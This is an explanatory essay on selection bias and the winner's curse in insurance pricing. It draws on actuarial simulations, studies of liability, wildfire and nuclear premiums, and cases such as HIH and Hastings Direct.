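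### Correcting when rivals do not

The break-even formula assumes that every competitor corrects for the bias. Suppose the insurer that estimated $800,000 for the fertilizer plant adds nothing, while the other four add the full $370,000. It now wins with a quote of $800,000, beating an insurer that estimated $600,000 but quoted $970,000. The market then selects for insurers that ignore the bias as well as for those with low estimates.

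Thaler asks what a company should do if it understands the winner's curse but its rivals don't. If it bids sensibly, it wins very little. It could bet on a fall in its rivals' share prices, but that is risky because oil shares rose with the oil price, even for companies that had overpaid for leases. He suggests explaining the mistake to the competitors, as Capen, Clapp and Campbell did by publishing their paper. Kagel and Levin mention a more suspicious reading, that talk of a curse could help oil companies coordinate on lower bids.

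Insurers face the same difficulty. In *The Winner's Curse and Other Real World Expletives*, a seminar for actuaries, Burn, Mata and Underwood (2017) warned that a thorough actuary may be "too expensive" even if the analysis is more accurate in the long run. In their example, a market has pillow factories and dynamite factories. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges both the same price, so it undercuts a better-informed rival on the dynamite factories. As more insurers with poor models enter, all insurers lose market share, but those with the best models lose the most.

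Staff inside a company can also undo the correction. Burn and colleagues ask who sets the final estimate of the expected loss, the actuary or the underwriter who decides whether to offer a policy and at what price. Kagel and Levin repeat a story from a geologist at a major oil company in Houston. The bidding department had cut its bids so far below the geologists' estimates that the company was winning very few auctions. The geologists wanted to drill, so they raised their estimates.

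### The surcharge for ambiguity

Insurers charge more when they are unsure how likely a loss is. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, surveyed actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers about imaginary risks. In some versions, all experts agreed on the chance of a loss. In others, the best estimate was the same but the experts disagreed widely, which the researchers call ambiguity.

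One scenario was a warranty on 100,000 computer components that cost $100 each to repair. The components either failed independently or all failed together. The table shows the actuaries' median answers as multiples of the expected loss.

| Chance of failure | Independent, experts agree | Independent, experts disagree | All fail together, experts agree | All fail together, experts disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
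| 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 | 5 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.2 | 11 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Between 14 and 22 actuaries answered each version, so the exact multiples are uncertain, but the other surveys found the same tendency. Underwriters priced a $1 million policy for an underground chemical tank with a 1 in 100 chance of leaking, so the expected loss was $10,000. They asked for $17,500 on average when experts agreed, $27,000 when experts disagreed about the chance, and $32,300 when the size of the loss was uncertain too. Reinsurers also charged more when the risk was ambiguous, though only 9 percent of those contacted gave usable answers.

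Kunreuther and colleagues attribute the surcharge to insurers' dislike of ambiguity and fear of insolvency. A manager's career suffers if the company fails, and other people will scrutinize the price. In 1991 Jeryl Mumpower had proposed another explanation, that the surcharge is a learned defence against the winner's curse. When experts disagree widely, insurers' estimates probably vary widely too, and the lowest is further below the true risk. Insurers that charge extra for such risks will lose less than those that don't, even if they can't explain why the extra charge is needed.

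The way insurers calculate the surcharge fits a learned rule of thumb. One actuary in the survey worked out the expected loss, multiplied it by 1.25 and labelled the multiplier "Conf factor". *Pricing ambiguity in catastrophe risk insurance* (Dietz and Niehörster, 2019) likewise describes insurers as using simple heuristics to raise premiums for ambiguity, instead of tools that formally link premiums to ambiguity. The construction managers had also protected themselves with rules they couldn't carry over to a new setting. But a rule of thumb could equally come from fear of insolvency.

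The warranty answers suggest that Mumpower's explanation accounts for at most part of the surcharge. The winner's curse depends on errors in estimating the expected loss, and the Winner's Curse GIRO Working Party showed that the volatility of the claims doesn't change it. If the surcharge were only a defence against the winner's curse, it would be about the same whether the components failed separately or together. But at a 1 in 100 chance, disagreement among experts roughly doubled the price for independent failures and raised the price for simultaneous failures about ninefold. Most of the second increase must have another cause, and fear of a ruinous loss is the obvious candidate. A sharper test would vary the number of rival insurers, because a loading for the winner's curse should rise with the number of rivals, while a loading for dislike of ambiguity should not.

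Insurers would need to charge some safety loading even without selection among them. Kubitza (2017), in *Do consumers benefit from more informed firms?*, models a market where all insurers share one estimate of the risk. Customers buy more cover when that estimate is too low and less when it is too high, so insurers sell most when they are undercharging and need the loading to break even. Kubitza expects the necessary loading to be larger when prices differ and customers can search for the lowest.

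### Low prices or missing cover

When insurers don't correct for selection bias, cover is cheap and easy to get, but premiums fall short when the claims arrive. When they do correct for it, customers see quotes well above most insurers' own estimates, or no quotes at all. Six actuaries in the survey refused to insure the risk at any price, and all six had received versions with an ambiguous probability.

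The reinsurers whom Kunreuther and colleagues interviewed would probably offer cover at a higher price if experts disagreed or the risk was unfamiliar, but they tended to decline if they suspected they were missing information that could matter. Raising the price does little to help in that case, because the customers who accept it may be the ones with something to hide.

Before the attacks of September 2001, insurers had essentially neglected the risk of terrorism on American soil, as Kubitza recounts. Afterwards, insurers and reinsurers excluded terrorism from most policies or severely restricted the cover. The estimates before 2001 were probably low because the whole industry made the same error, so the low prices were not in themselves evidence of selection.

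High prices are also ambiguous evidence that insurers are correcting for the bias. In the early 1990s few American insurers would cover leaks from underground storage tanks, and the states set up funds whose implied premiums were about a tenth of what commercial insurers would have charged. The insurers may have been allowing for the winner's curse, but they may instead have feared insolvency or expected the owners of the worst tanks to apply. The funds' implied premiums may also have been too low, since taxes on gasoline distributors helped pay for the funds.

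The way prices respond to new information could help show whether competitors are already correcting for the bias. In some of Kagel and Levin's auctions, the experimenters announced the lowest private estimate before bidding began. This should raise the price among rational bidders, because it reduces the uncertainty that makes them cautious. It did so in groups of three or four. In groups of six or seven, where the winner's curse was strong, it lowered the price by $1.79 on average instead of raising it by the predicted $1.78, because it corrected the most optimistic bidders. In insurance, the effects are reversed. A good public study of a hazard should lower premiums if insurers have been allowing for their ignorance and raise them if they have not. Kunreuther and colleagues expect better studies of earthquakes and storage tanks to make cover cheaper, which assumes that insurers already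 charge for their uncertainty.

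## What ordinary insurance markets show

Insurers of cars, houses and businesses have many claims to learn from. If selection bias matters in these markets, claims should take up more of the premium where more insurers compete, and insurers with poor information should either lose money or charge extra to protect themselves. Researchers have found signs of both patterns, but these can have other causes.

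### Simulated markets

The Winner's Curse GIRO Working Party simulated a market of up to ten identical insurers. Each aims for a loss ratio (claims as a share of premiums) of 70 percent, with the rest covering expenses and profit. The correct premium for every policy is 100, the insurers' quotes vary around it with a standard deviation of 10, and customers always choose the cheapest. Over 10,000 policies, a single insurer meets its target. With two insurers, the average winning quote falls to 94.39 and the loss ratio rises to 74.2 percent. With ten, the average winning quote is 84.57 and the loss ratio is 82.8 percent.

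The working party's formula also gives the loss ratio for other amounts of scatter:

| Standard deviation of quotes | 2 insurers | 5 insurers | 10 insurers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 72% | 74% | 76% |
| 10% | 74% | 79% | 83% |
| 20% | 79% | 91% | 101% |

In the worst case shown, claims exceed premiums before the insurers have paid any expenses.

These losses needn't last. If the same five insurers compete for years, each sees claims running at 79 percent and raises its prices until the ratio is back to 70 percent, even if it has never heard of the winner's curse. The problem returns when more competitors arrive, because prices allow only for the old number of competitors. The working party points out that insurance profits could rise and fall in a cycle for this reason, even if no insurer changed its prices.

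The simulations also show why an insurer can't easily avoid this selection bias by itself. If one of four insurers raises its prices by 10 percent, its loss ratio falls from 78.1 to 75.3 percent, not to the 71.0 percent it might expect, because the policies it still wins are the ones whose risk it underestimated most. Its market share drops from 25 to 8 percent.

A more accurate model has a similar drawback. When one insurer's quotes had half the scatter of its rivals', its loss ratio was much lower, but it lost business to rivals that made larger mistakes, and in a crowded market it sold very little. It could win the business back by cutting prices. Against six less accurate rivals, a 4 percent discount restored its market share, and its loss ratio was still lower than theirs.

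An insurer whose quotes had twice the scatter of the others' won more policies than its rivals and lost more on them. With only one rival, the two would split the business evenly, but the same assumptions imply a loss ratio of about 82 percent for the less accurate insurer and 73 percent for the other. Fast growth can therefore be a bad sign for an insurer, particularly in a line of business it has just entered.

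### Quotes from British insurers

The working party then used real quotes to build an imaginary price-comparison website. The company Consumer Intelligence supplied household insurance quotes from 39 insurers' own websites. The actuaries added the insurers to the site one at a time and averaged the results over 20 random orders. They assumed that customers always take the cheapest quote and that a household's claims are the same whichever insurer it chooses.

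For household insurance, the loss ratio was 60 percent with one insurer on the site. It rose to 67 percent with two insurers and 97 percent with all 39, although the last one added only 0.2 percentage points. For car insurance, the ratio rose from 90 percent with one insurer to 123 percent with 51. If the quotes followed a bell curve, these increases would correspond to a standard deviation of about 18 percent for household quotes and 12 percent for car quotes. The actuaries also thought household prices varied more, and noted that insurers tend to use more advanced methods to price car insurance.

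In their example, an insurer starts selling through comparison websites. Its customers used to compare about two quotes, and now 40 percent of them compare about 30. If the loss ratio on those customers rises from 70 to 95 percent, the insurer needs to raise all its prices by about 14 percent to get back to 70 percent overall, and it will lose customers by doing so.

However, this exercise probably overstates selection bias. A household's claims didn't depend on the insurer, so the loss ratio rose only because the cheapest price fell. An insurer may charge less because it has lower costs, wants a particular type of customer, or accepts a loss on the basic policy to sell extras. The study measured how much customers could save by shopping around, and only part of that saving comes from insurers' mistakes.

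Data from a website where insurers bid to cover vehicle fleets have the advantage of recording real purchases. A broker posts the fleet's details, its recent claims and a guide price that indicates what it would take to win the business. The lowest bidder won about 90 percent of the business. Winning bids tended to be further below the guide price when a fleet received more bids, and no sale with five or more bids closed above it.

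The working party sees some evidence of a winner's curse here, provided that the guide price is a reasonable estimate of the right premium. But a broker has a reason to set the guide price low. More bids would also lower the price even if all insurers knew the expected claims exactly and differed only in their costs. The working party does not report the fleets' later claims, which would be needed to show that the winners had underestimated the risk. Most fleets also attracted little competition. In March 2009 the average was 1.36 bids per fleet, or about two for those where a sale went through.

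The working party also surveyed insurance brokers and received 33 replies. Eleven brokers said they placed business with the cheapest insurer every time, and 20 said they did so sometimes. As a group, the brokers ranked price as the most important factor and the strength of the insurer's brand as the least important. Almost two thirds typically collected fewer than five quotes.

More than half of the brokers said the highest quote was typically 50 to 100 percent above the lowest, and another 18 percent reported a larger gap. If errors caused all of a 50 to 100 percent gap, the square-root rule for the lowest estimate implies that the lowest quote would be roughly 20 to 30 percent too low. The true shortfall is probably smaller, because quotes also differ for reasons other than error. The sample was small, and the working party recruited it through personal contacts.

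### Two cheap insurers

In 2008 the British car insurer Hastings Direct cancelled about 4,500 policies after discovering that a software error had made them much too cheap. The error had attracted business, because customers comparing prices were more likely to choose Hastings when the error was large. The regulator fined the company £735,000.

The Australian insurer HIH is a more famous case, but it's less clear what went wrong. HIH sold public liability insurance, which covers claims by members of the public for injury or damage. In the 1990s it cut its prices to gain market share. Late in the decade, competitors began to leave the market or charge more, and industry statistics showed that public liability cover was losing money. HIH kept its prices low and eventually collapsed. The other insurers could then charge realistic prices. The increase was painful for customers who had paid too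 little for years, and sports clubs and social organisations struggled to find cover they could afford.

The working party calls HIH an extreme example of the winner's curse, but it also reports that HIH needed cash from new premiums to meet its mounting losses. Such an insurer has a reason to sell cheaply even if it knows exactly what the claims will cost, because premiums arrive before claims. Customers chose HIH for its low prices, but those prices may have reflected its need for cash more than a low estimate of the risk.

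### Poor information or moral hazard

Harrington and Danzon (1994), in *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets*, tried to separate these two explanations statistically. They studied general liability insurance for American businesses, which covers injuries from defective products, among other things. Prices fell in the early 1980s, then rose sharply in the middle of the decade, when many businesses had trouble getting cover.

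One possible explanation was that some insurers, particularly inexperienced ones, had poor information, underestimated future claims and failed to correct for the winner's curse. The other was moral hazard. An insurer's owners can't lose more than they have invested, and in the United States guaranty funds pay many of the claims when an insurer fails. Customers therefore have less reason to avoid a financially weak insurer, and the funds didn't charge riskier insurers more. Liability insurers also collect premiums years before they pay most claims. An insurer with little capital or reputation to lose could therefore grow by selling cheap policies and leave others to cover the losses if it failed.

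Either type of insurer could drive down prices across the whole market. A sound insurer spends money to find and screen customers, and earns it back when they renew. If a rival undercuts it, the sound insurer may cut its prices too, because a temporary loss costs less than losing those customers.

Harrington and Danzon had no data on the prices of comparable policies, so they looked for two signs of underpricing. An insurer that undercharges should grow faster than others. It should also have to raise its forecast of claim costs later, either because it was too optimistic or because it deliberately understated the forecast to hide its low prices. For about 240 insurers in each year from 1980 to 1982, they measured how much the forecast was revised over five years and compared the revision with premium growth.

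Harrington and Danzon then asked which insurers showed both traces. Heavy use of reinsurance was one sign of moral hazard. Regulators looked mainly at the liabilities an insurer kept, so an insurer could hide risky growth by passing policies on to reinsurers, including weak ones. Mutuals should be less prone to moral hazard, because their managers, and perhaps the customers who own them, have less to gain from a gamble. As signs of poor information, they used recent entry into the market and a small share of business in general liability.

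| Type of insurer | Later revisions to forecasts | Premium growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy user of reinsurance | Larger in all three years, clearly so in two | Faster in all three years |
| Mutual | 14 to 37 percentage points smaller | 3 to 13 percentage points slower |
| New to general liability | No larger | Clearly faster in two years |
| New to property and liability insurance altogether | No larger | Clearly faster in one year |
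| Specialist in general liability | Smaller, but mostly within the range of chance | Slower, clearly so in two years |

The signs of moral hazard were mostly associated with both larger upward forecast revisions and faster growth. New entrants grew quickly but didn't revise their forecasts upwards more than others, so their growth probably didn't come from low prices. Harrington and Danzon concluded that the evidence supported moral hazard rather than poor information. Two other signs of risk-taking, high debts relative to assets and large holdings of shares, showed no consistent effect. Heavy users of reinsurance may also have sold riskier types of policy, which would explain their larger revisions but wouldn't easily explain the faster growth of the business they didn't reinsure.

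The test of poor information was weak, though. The samples included only 16 new entrants in 1980 and 25 in 1982, and entrants never had more than 3.6 percent of the market, so only a large effect would have stood out. Entrants also have little reputation to lose, as Harrington and Danzon note, so even a positive result could have been due to moral hazard. Price cuts by rivals would have made any effect harder to detect by reducing the differences between insurers. In 1981, specialists had both smaller revisions and slower growth, with about the same statistical confidence as one of the results for mutuals that the researchers counted in favour of moral hazard.

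A deeper problem is that an insurer can have the lowest estimate without being inexperienced. In the working party's simulations, all the insurers are equally competent, and the winner still underestimates the claims. Comparing new and established insurers can't detect this, because an established insurer is as likely as a new one to be the unlucky winner. The study is therefore good evidence that naive newcomers didn't cause the price cuts, but much weaker evidence about whether experienced insurers were selling the policies they had underestimated.

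Insurers with larger revisions grew faster in all three years, which fits either explanation. However, the statistical method relied on the part of the revisions that reinsurance, debts and shareholdings could predict. The researchers had treated these as signs of moral hazard, so the result gives little support to the other explanation. When they left out a few extreme cases, the result also became weaker in two of the three years.

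Shared error was large in these years. The average insurer raised its forecast by 19 percent for accidents in 1980 and by 39 percent for accidents in 1982. Reinsurers, which often cover only the most expensive part of a claim, revised their forecasts by 43 to 60 percentage points more than other insurers with similar characteristics, but they didn't grow faster. Harrington and Danzon attribute this to a change in claim costs that surprised the whole industry. Many policies from the early 1980s would have been too cheap even if customers had chosen their insurers at random.

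*"Crises" in medical malpractice insurance* (Harrington, Danzon and Epstein, 2008), a later study, left the question more open. It applied similar methods to insurance for American doctors between 1994 and 1999. Prices were stable or falling in those years but then rose steeply, and the largest insurer in the field withdrew in 2001. Among growing insurers, the fastest-growing again tended to have the largest upward revisions. Underpricing was probably more common among insurers that didn't specialise in covering doctors. Harrington and colleagues say these insurers may have had poor information, weak incentives to stay solvent, or both.

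### Wildfire insurance in California

In California, by contrast, poorly informed insurers seem to charge too much. Boomhower, Fowlie and colleagues (2024), in *How Are Insurance Markets Adapting to Climate Change?*, studied insurance for houses in areas with significant wildfire risk. California makes insurers file their pricing formulas publicly, so the researchers could calculate what six large insurers would charge for each of about 100,000 houses. They compared these prices with estimates of each house's average yearly fire loss from simulations by the data company CoreLogic.

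Five of the insurers operate across the state, and their average prices were almost the same, around $2,400 a year. But the lowest and highest prices available for the same house differed by nearly $1,500 on average. A large part of the difference comes from how finely the insurers distinguish between houses. State Farm, the biggest, divides the state into squares one kilometre across. USAA and Liberty Mutual group houses by zip code. Allstate and Nationwide sort them by broad risk scores, and houses with the same score can differ greatly in their expected losses.

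An insurer with a coarse risk model can lose its safer customers to a competitor with a more precise one. Suppose ten houses have the same risk score, but five have an expected fire loss of $200 a year and five $800, and only State Farm can tell them apart. If a rival charges all ten the average of $500, State Farm can offer the safer houses a lower price, leaving the rival with only the dangerous ones. Ignoring other costs, the rival then has to charge $800 to break even, or stop insuring houses with that score.

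Boomhower and colleagues found this pattern in the prices. They calculated that each extra dollar of expected fire loss should raise the premium by $1 to $1.18. The 18 cents pay for the capital an insurer needs to survive a bad year.

| Insurer | Share of the variation in fire risk that its categories capture | Increase in premium per extra dollar of expected fire loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State Farm | 82% | $1.10 |
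| Liberty Mutual | 47% | $2.46 |
| USAA | 43% | $2.17 |
| Allstate | 18% | $2.87 |
| Nationwide | 16% | $3.42 |

State Farm's prices rose about as fast as its costs, while the other insurers' prices rose two to three times as fast. In the more dangerous categories, Allstate charged roughly enough to cover all but the riskiest tenth of houses. In effect, the insurers with coarser models added a loading to break even, and it was largest where houses in the same category differed most.

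The researchers didn't know which insurer each household had chosen, so they assumed that each household took the cheaper of State Farm and one rival. When Allstate was the rival, the houses it won had typical expected fire losses about 68 percent higher than houses that looked the same to Allstate but went to State Farm. For the other rivals, the difference was between about 40 and 75 percent. When they assumed that households would switch insurers only to save at least $500, the differences shrank to between about 13 and 31 percent. Real households do seem reluctant to switch, since customers had historically cancelled only about 8 percent of policies a year.

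Some insurers stopped competing for high-risk houses. In 2021 Allstate and Nationwide offered no new policies for most houses with a risk score above 30, on a scale from 5 to 100, while State Farm accepted many more of them. Regulation probably contributed. An insurer that requests an average price increase of more than 6.9 percent is more likely to face a costly public hearing, and requests cluster at exactly that figure. An insurer that can't raise its prices enough to cover the houses its rivals avoid can only withdraw. Good information didn't protect the market from rising losses and limits on prices, since by 2025 State Farm had also begun to limit new policies.

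Boomhower and colleagues consider other explanations for the steep prices. Insurers with coarse models might dislike ambiguity more or need more capital to cover wildfires. The insurers looked similar in past loss ratios and in how well they had spread their risks, which makes a large difference in capital costs less likely. CoreLogic's estimates could also be wrong, but the pattern was similar with wildfire data from the U.S. Forest Service.

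In California, one insurer knows more than the others, and they seem to be aware of it, whereas the five insurers in the fertilizer plant example were equally well informed and made independent errors. In the working party's simulations, the insurer with the worst model sold the most policies and lost the most money because it ignored the winner's curse. Allstate and Nationwide, by contrast, charged more for risky houses and declined to insure many of them. An insurer with poor information can therefore be either the cheapest in the market or one of the most expensive, depending on whether it corrects for what it doesn't know.

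Better information for everyone should then lower some prices. In the researchers' economic model, giving the less-informed insurers more detailed risk information usually reduced the average price and let those insurers stay in the market. No one has tried this in California, but the prediction fits the idea that a public study lowers premiums when insurers have been charging extra because they know too little about the risk.

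### Telling the causes apart

A low premium can come from low costs, a need for cash, an industry-wide error, or an error by the insurer that won the business. The last three can lead to large losses or bankruptcy, so when a cheap insurer fails, selection bias isn't necessarily the cause.

The number of competing quotes could help separate these causes. If insurers tend to win the policies whose risk they underestimate, claims should exceed an insurer's own forecast by more on policies it won against ten rivals than on similar policies it won against one. An error shared by all insurers would raise claims above the forecast by about the same amount in both cases. An insurer that knowingly undercharges to raise cash would have an accurate private forecast, although its published one might be too low.

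None of these studies could make that comparison. The fleet website recorded the number of bids but not the later claims. Harrington and Danzon had data on revised claim forecasts but not on how many insurers had competed for each policy, and Boomhower and colleagues had prices but no record of who bought what. An insurer that keeps records of its lost quotes and its rivals' bids could make the comparison on its own car or household policies, where a few years of claims would be enough.

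## Why rare catastrophes weaken the correction

Car and household insurers can correct for the winner's curse without knowing the concept, because they learn from a few years of claims that their prices are too low. An insurer of rare disasters may wait many decades for enough claims to learn this. Meanwhile, competition, limited liability and shared models can all push its prices down.

### Ten years without a loss

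Suppose two insurers price the same event, an explosion that would cost $100 million. One puts the yearly chance at 1 in 200 and the other at 1 in 1,000, so their estimates of the expected loss are $500,000 and $100,000 a year. Ten years without an explosion are only weak evidence for the lower estimate, even if the insurer that made it feels vindicated. The chance of ten such years is 95 percent if the higher estimate is right and 99 percent if the lower one is. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely to be right should now give the lower one a 51 percent chance.

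| Years without a loss | Chance if the risk is 1 in 200 | Chance if the risk is 1 in 1,000 | Probability that the optimist is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 95% | 99% | 51% |
| 50 | 78% | 95% | 55% |
| 100 | 61% | 90% | 60% |
| 500 | 8% | 61% | 88% |

The odds would take about 750 quiet years to reach 20 to 1 in the optimist's favour. A single explosion multiplies the odds in favour of the cautious insurer by five, and it would take 400 quiet years to reverse that shift.

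By the same arithmetic, an insurer that gave both estimates equal weight would start with an expected loss of $300,000 a year. Ten years without an explosion would justify lowering that figure to about $296,000.

Insurers learn faster when they insure many similar plants. With 100 plants over ten years, the cautious insurer expects five explosions and the optimist expects one. The probability of a decade without explosions is 37 percent if the optimist is right and less than 1 percent if the cautious insurer is right. This only works if the plants resemble one another and explode independently. A hurricane damages thousands of houses at once, so a thousand policies in one city provide little more evidence than a single policy.

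*Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (Wood 1981) gives an example from nuclear power. American reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without a catastrophic accident. Even if the true risk were 1 in 300 per reactor-year, the chance of such a record would be 19 percent.

Hurricanes are much more common than nuclear accidents, but data on them are still thin. *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain* (Bradley, 2024) reports that the standard database for the Atlantic coast of the United States contains about 300 storms, of which only a third count as major. Each region has too few storms for a reliable statistical model, so modellers often add artificial ones. Climate change also makes past storms a poorer guide to future ones.

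### How the underpricer grows

If the true risk is 1 in 200, the optimist loses $400,000 a year on average by charging $100,000. But it has a 95 percent chance of collecting $1 million in premiums over the first ten years without a claim. The cautious insurer will have sold nothing in that time. Even if the optimist covers ten unrelated plants on the same terms, it has a 61 percent chance of getting through the decade without a loss. Its managers will then look very successful, even though they collected only $10 million for cover that should have cost $50 million.

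Selection builds up over time here, whereas in earlier examples it happened once, when a customer took the lowest quote. The optimistic insurer can use its apparent profits to hire staff and write more policies, while its cautious rival has to cut prices or find other business.

A low estimate can also reduce the capital an insurer thinks it needs. In the standard theory that Bradley describes, an insurer holds enough capital to keep its chance of ruin below a fixed limit, and its prices have to cover the cost of that capital. Suppose the limit is 1 in 500 a year and the plant is the insurer's only policy. The cautious insurer needs the full $100 million, because it thinks an explosion is more likely than the limit allows. The optimist thinks an explosion is less likely than the limit, so it needs no capital under this rule. If capital costs 5 percent a year, the cautious insurer has to charge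 $5.5 million and the optimist still only $100,000. The fivefold difference in their estimates therefore produces a 55-fold difference in price. The effect would be smaller for an insurer with many other policies, because the same capital can back several risks.

A cautious insurer with other lines of business can leave the market and return after a disaster, when prices are high. After the attacks of September 2001, the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. But an insurer that waits does nothing to raise the price before the disaster, when a higher price might have encouraged precautions.

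### Losses larger than the company

Limited liability weakens the correction even when a company knows the risk exactly. Suppose a company has $50 million in assets and a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. Its own expected loss is at most $50,000 a year. A safety system that halves the risk would cost $1 million a year and prevent an average of $5 million a year in damage, so the company ought to install it. But the system would reduce the company's own expected loss by at most $25,000 a year.

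But the company won't spend $1 million to save itself $25,000. The system would pay for itself only if the company had at least $2 billion to lose.

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this judgment-proof problem in detail, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) reports strong evidence for it from studies of environmental damage. T. Randolph Beard pointed out an effect that works in the other direction. Money that a company spends on safety is money it can't lose in an accident, so victims effectively pay part of the cost of precautions. This subsidy hardly matters for rare disasters, because at a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident it is a tenth of a cent per dollar spent on safety.

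Insurers can be judgment-proof too. Suppose an insurer with $20 million in capital agrees with the cautious estimate of 1 in 200 for the $100 million explosion. Its owners' expected loss is only $100,000 a year, so it can offer the same price as the optimist without underestimating the risk. It also has less reason to correct a mistaken estimate. If it wrongly believed the risk was 1 in 1,000, the error would cost its owners $80,000 a year, compared with $400,000 for an insurer that could pay the whole claim.

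The law sometimes sets the limit instead. *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000) examines Canadian nuclear plants, whose operators were liable for at most 75 million Canadian dollars. An operator's expected liability is then the sum, over all possible accidents, of

chance of the accident × the damage or $75 million, whichever is smaller

An accident with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance adds $7,500 to this total whether it would cause $1 billion or $100 billion in damage, so neither the operator nor its insurer has a financial reason to find out which figure is correct.

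### When every insurer uses the same model

Since Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in 1992, insurers have relied increasingly on catastrophe models from specialist companies. The models simulate thousands of possible storms or earthquakes and estimate the damage. When insurers use the same model, there is little selection bias among them, but the model's errors affect all their prices.

Scientists disagree much more than a single model reflects. Bradley cites a 2007 assessment for Florida that used 972 models of hurricane risk. The modelling company Risk Management Solutions combines 13 models to produce its preferred forecast of how often hurricanes will reach land. Someone has to choose which models to include and how to weight them, and those choices can also be biased.

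In Insurance Day's *Are catastrophe models broken?*, Rick Thomas, a managing director at Acrisure Re, argues that the accepted view of risk becomes too optimistic after a few years without large losses. Buyers want low premiums, and brokers win or lose clients on price. Reinsurers compete for customers and for investors, who prefer portfolios that look profitable. Even a rating agency can lose business to a less conservative rival. Thomas thinks regulators have the least direct incentive to underestimate the risk, but they too face public anger when premiums rise.

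According to Thomas, these pressures were strong in the quiet years between 2011 and 2017. When large losses arrived, the market went from underestimating the risk to overestimating it. Shared models also protect the people who use them. If every insurer relies on the same forecast, a manager can blame the model for a loss and point out that competitors made the same mistake.

Thomas gives an insider's account of incentives, not a statistical test. Some optimism after quiet years is reasonable, especially for storms that cause losses every few years. But in the earlier example, a quiet decade justifies lowering the estimate by about 1 percent for the rarest events, which cause the largest losses. A larger reduction would need other evidence.

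By contrast, the surcharge for ambiguity raises prices, and Bradley cites evidence that reinsurers in particular charge it. But a widely accepted model might reduce the surcharge, because insurers who see only one forecast may not realise how much experts disagree.

### Nuclear premiums and the Rasmussen study

Trout examined how well insurers had priced nuclear accidents, terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks. Their record seems strongest on nuclear accidents. In 1975 a government study led by Norman Rasmussen estimated that a reactor core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years. Insurance premiums in 1981 implied a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years, a risk 50 times higher. Trout concludes from the later accident record that the insurers were more accurate.

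The figure of 1 in 400 comes from Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*. The researchers inferred the probability from insurers' premiums because the insurers hadn't published one. The average liability premium was $380,000 per reactor. They subtracted 30 percent for expenses and similar allowances and assumed that major accidents accounted for 99 percent of the remaining expected losses, which left about $263,000 a year. If a major accident would cost the insurers between $73 million and $93 million, the premium implied one accident every 277 to 353 reactor-years.

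The researchers then adjusted for the interest insurers earn before paying claims and for premiums they later refund. This and similar calculations for property insurance gave a figure of about 1 in 400, with a range of 1 in 750 to 1 in 200.

A premium can also include compensation for bearing risk. Chernick and colleagues assumed there was none beyond the 30 percent already removed. If it was 10 percent, their estimate of the risk is about 10 percent too high. Loadings alone are unlikely to explain the gap with Rasmussen, since 98 percent of the money counted as covering claims would have to be loadings instead.

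But the two estimates covered different accidents. Rasmussen's figure was for a melted core, while insurers could face large claims without one. Chernick and colleagues warned that the results were not strictly comparable and noted that the claims after the Three Mile Island accident might not have counted in Rasmussen's study.

Insurers set the 1981 premiums after the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. Chernick and colleagues counted one accident of this severity in 517 reactor-years, so an insurer could have arrived at roughly 1 in 400 from the accident record alone.

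Wood provides a better test, using premiums from before the accident. Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, analysed them in 1973 for a licensing hearing on the Three Mile Island plant itself. Insurers charged $32,500 for the first million dollars of cover on a typical reactor, but only $1,000 for each million above $40 million. After deducting 42 percent for expenses, Denenberg inferred a 1 in 1,700 yearly chance of an accident with losses above $40 million.

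The damage claims from Three Mile Island came to $25 million. Wood used the same method to calculate that the premiums implied an accident of that size once in about 1,060 reactor-years, while Rasmussen's study implied one in 33,000. The accident happened after about 500 reactor-years, so on this crude measure the insurers had underestimated the risk by a factor of two and Rasmussen by a factor of 66.

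One accident is strong evidence against Rasmussen's figure, which implies only a 1.5 percent chance of such an accident within 500 reactor-years. The insurers' figure implies a chance of about 38 percent. But a true risk of 1 in 300 per reactor-year would imply 81 percent, so the accident can't show that the insurers were right.

Wood also explains why Rasmussen's estimate was likely to be low. Rasmussen's team listed the ways an accident could start and traced each to its possible outcomes, so any sequence they missed made the total too small. Insurers had a financial reason to allow for such omissions, but the general manager of the insurance pools said no company would commit its money for less than $1,000 per million dollars of cover. The price of the upper layers may therefore have been a minimum charge rather than an estimate of the risk.

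*Preparing for the Improbable*, by Dubin and Rothwell (1987), gives a much higher figure. The average premium was then about $800,000. They assumed that administration took 60 percent of the premium and that a serious accident would cost the insurers $35 million, and calculated a 0.9 percent yearly chance of such an accident. This was at least 30 times the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) estimate. They concluded that the insurance was very expensive to run, that insurers thought reactors more dangerous than regulators did, or both.

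| Calculation | Date of premiums | Type of accident | Implied chance per reactor-year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wood | 1973 | About $25 million in damage to the public | 1 in 1,060 |
| Chernick and colleagues | 1981 | Roughly, serious enough to close the reactor for good | 1 in 400 |
| Dubin and Rothwell | About 1987 | Substantial radiation and damage outside the plant | 1 in 110 |

Some of the tenfold difference comes from the definitions of an accident and the assumptions about expenses. Three Mile Island probably also made insurers more cautious. Premiums can therefore show that insurers were much less optimistic than Rasmussen, but they can't establish a precise probability.

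The later record is less favourable to the insurers than Trout suggests. With 100 reactors, an annual risk of 1 in 400 per reactor would mean a serious accident every four years on average. No American power reactor has had an accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979. Devanney says in *The Price Anderson Suicide Pact*, an essay on American nuclear liability law, that the insurers collected more than $4 billion in premiums over 50 years and paid $150 million in claims. They refunded some of those premiums, including 37 percent of the 1973 total, but the margin still looks large.

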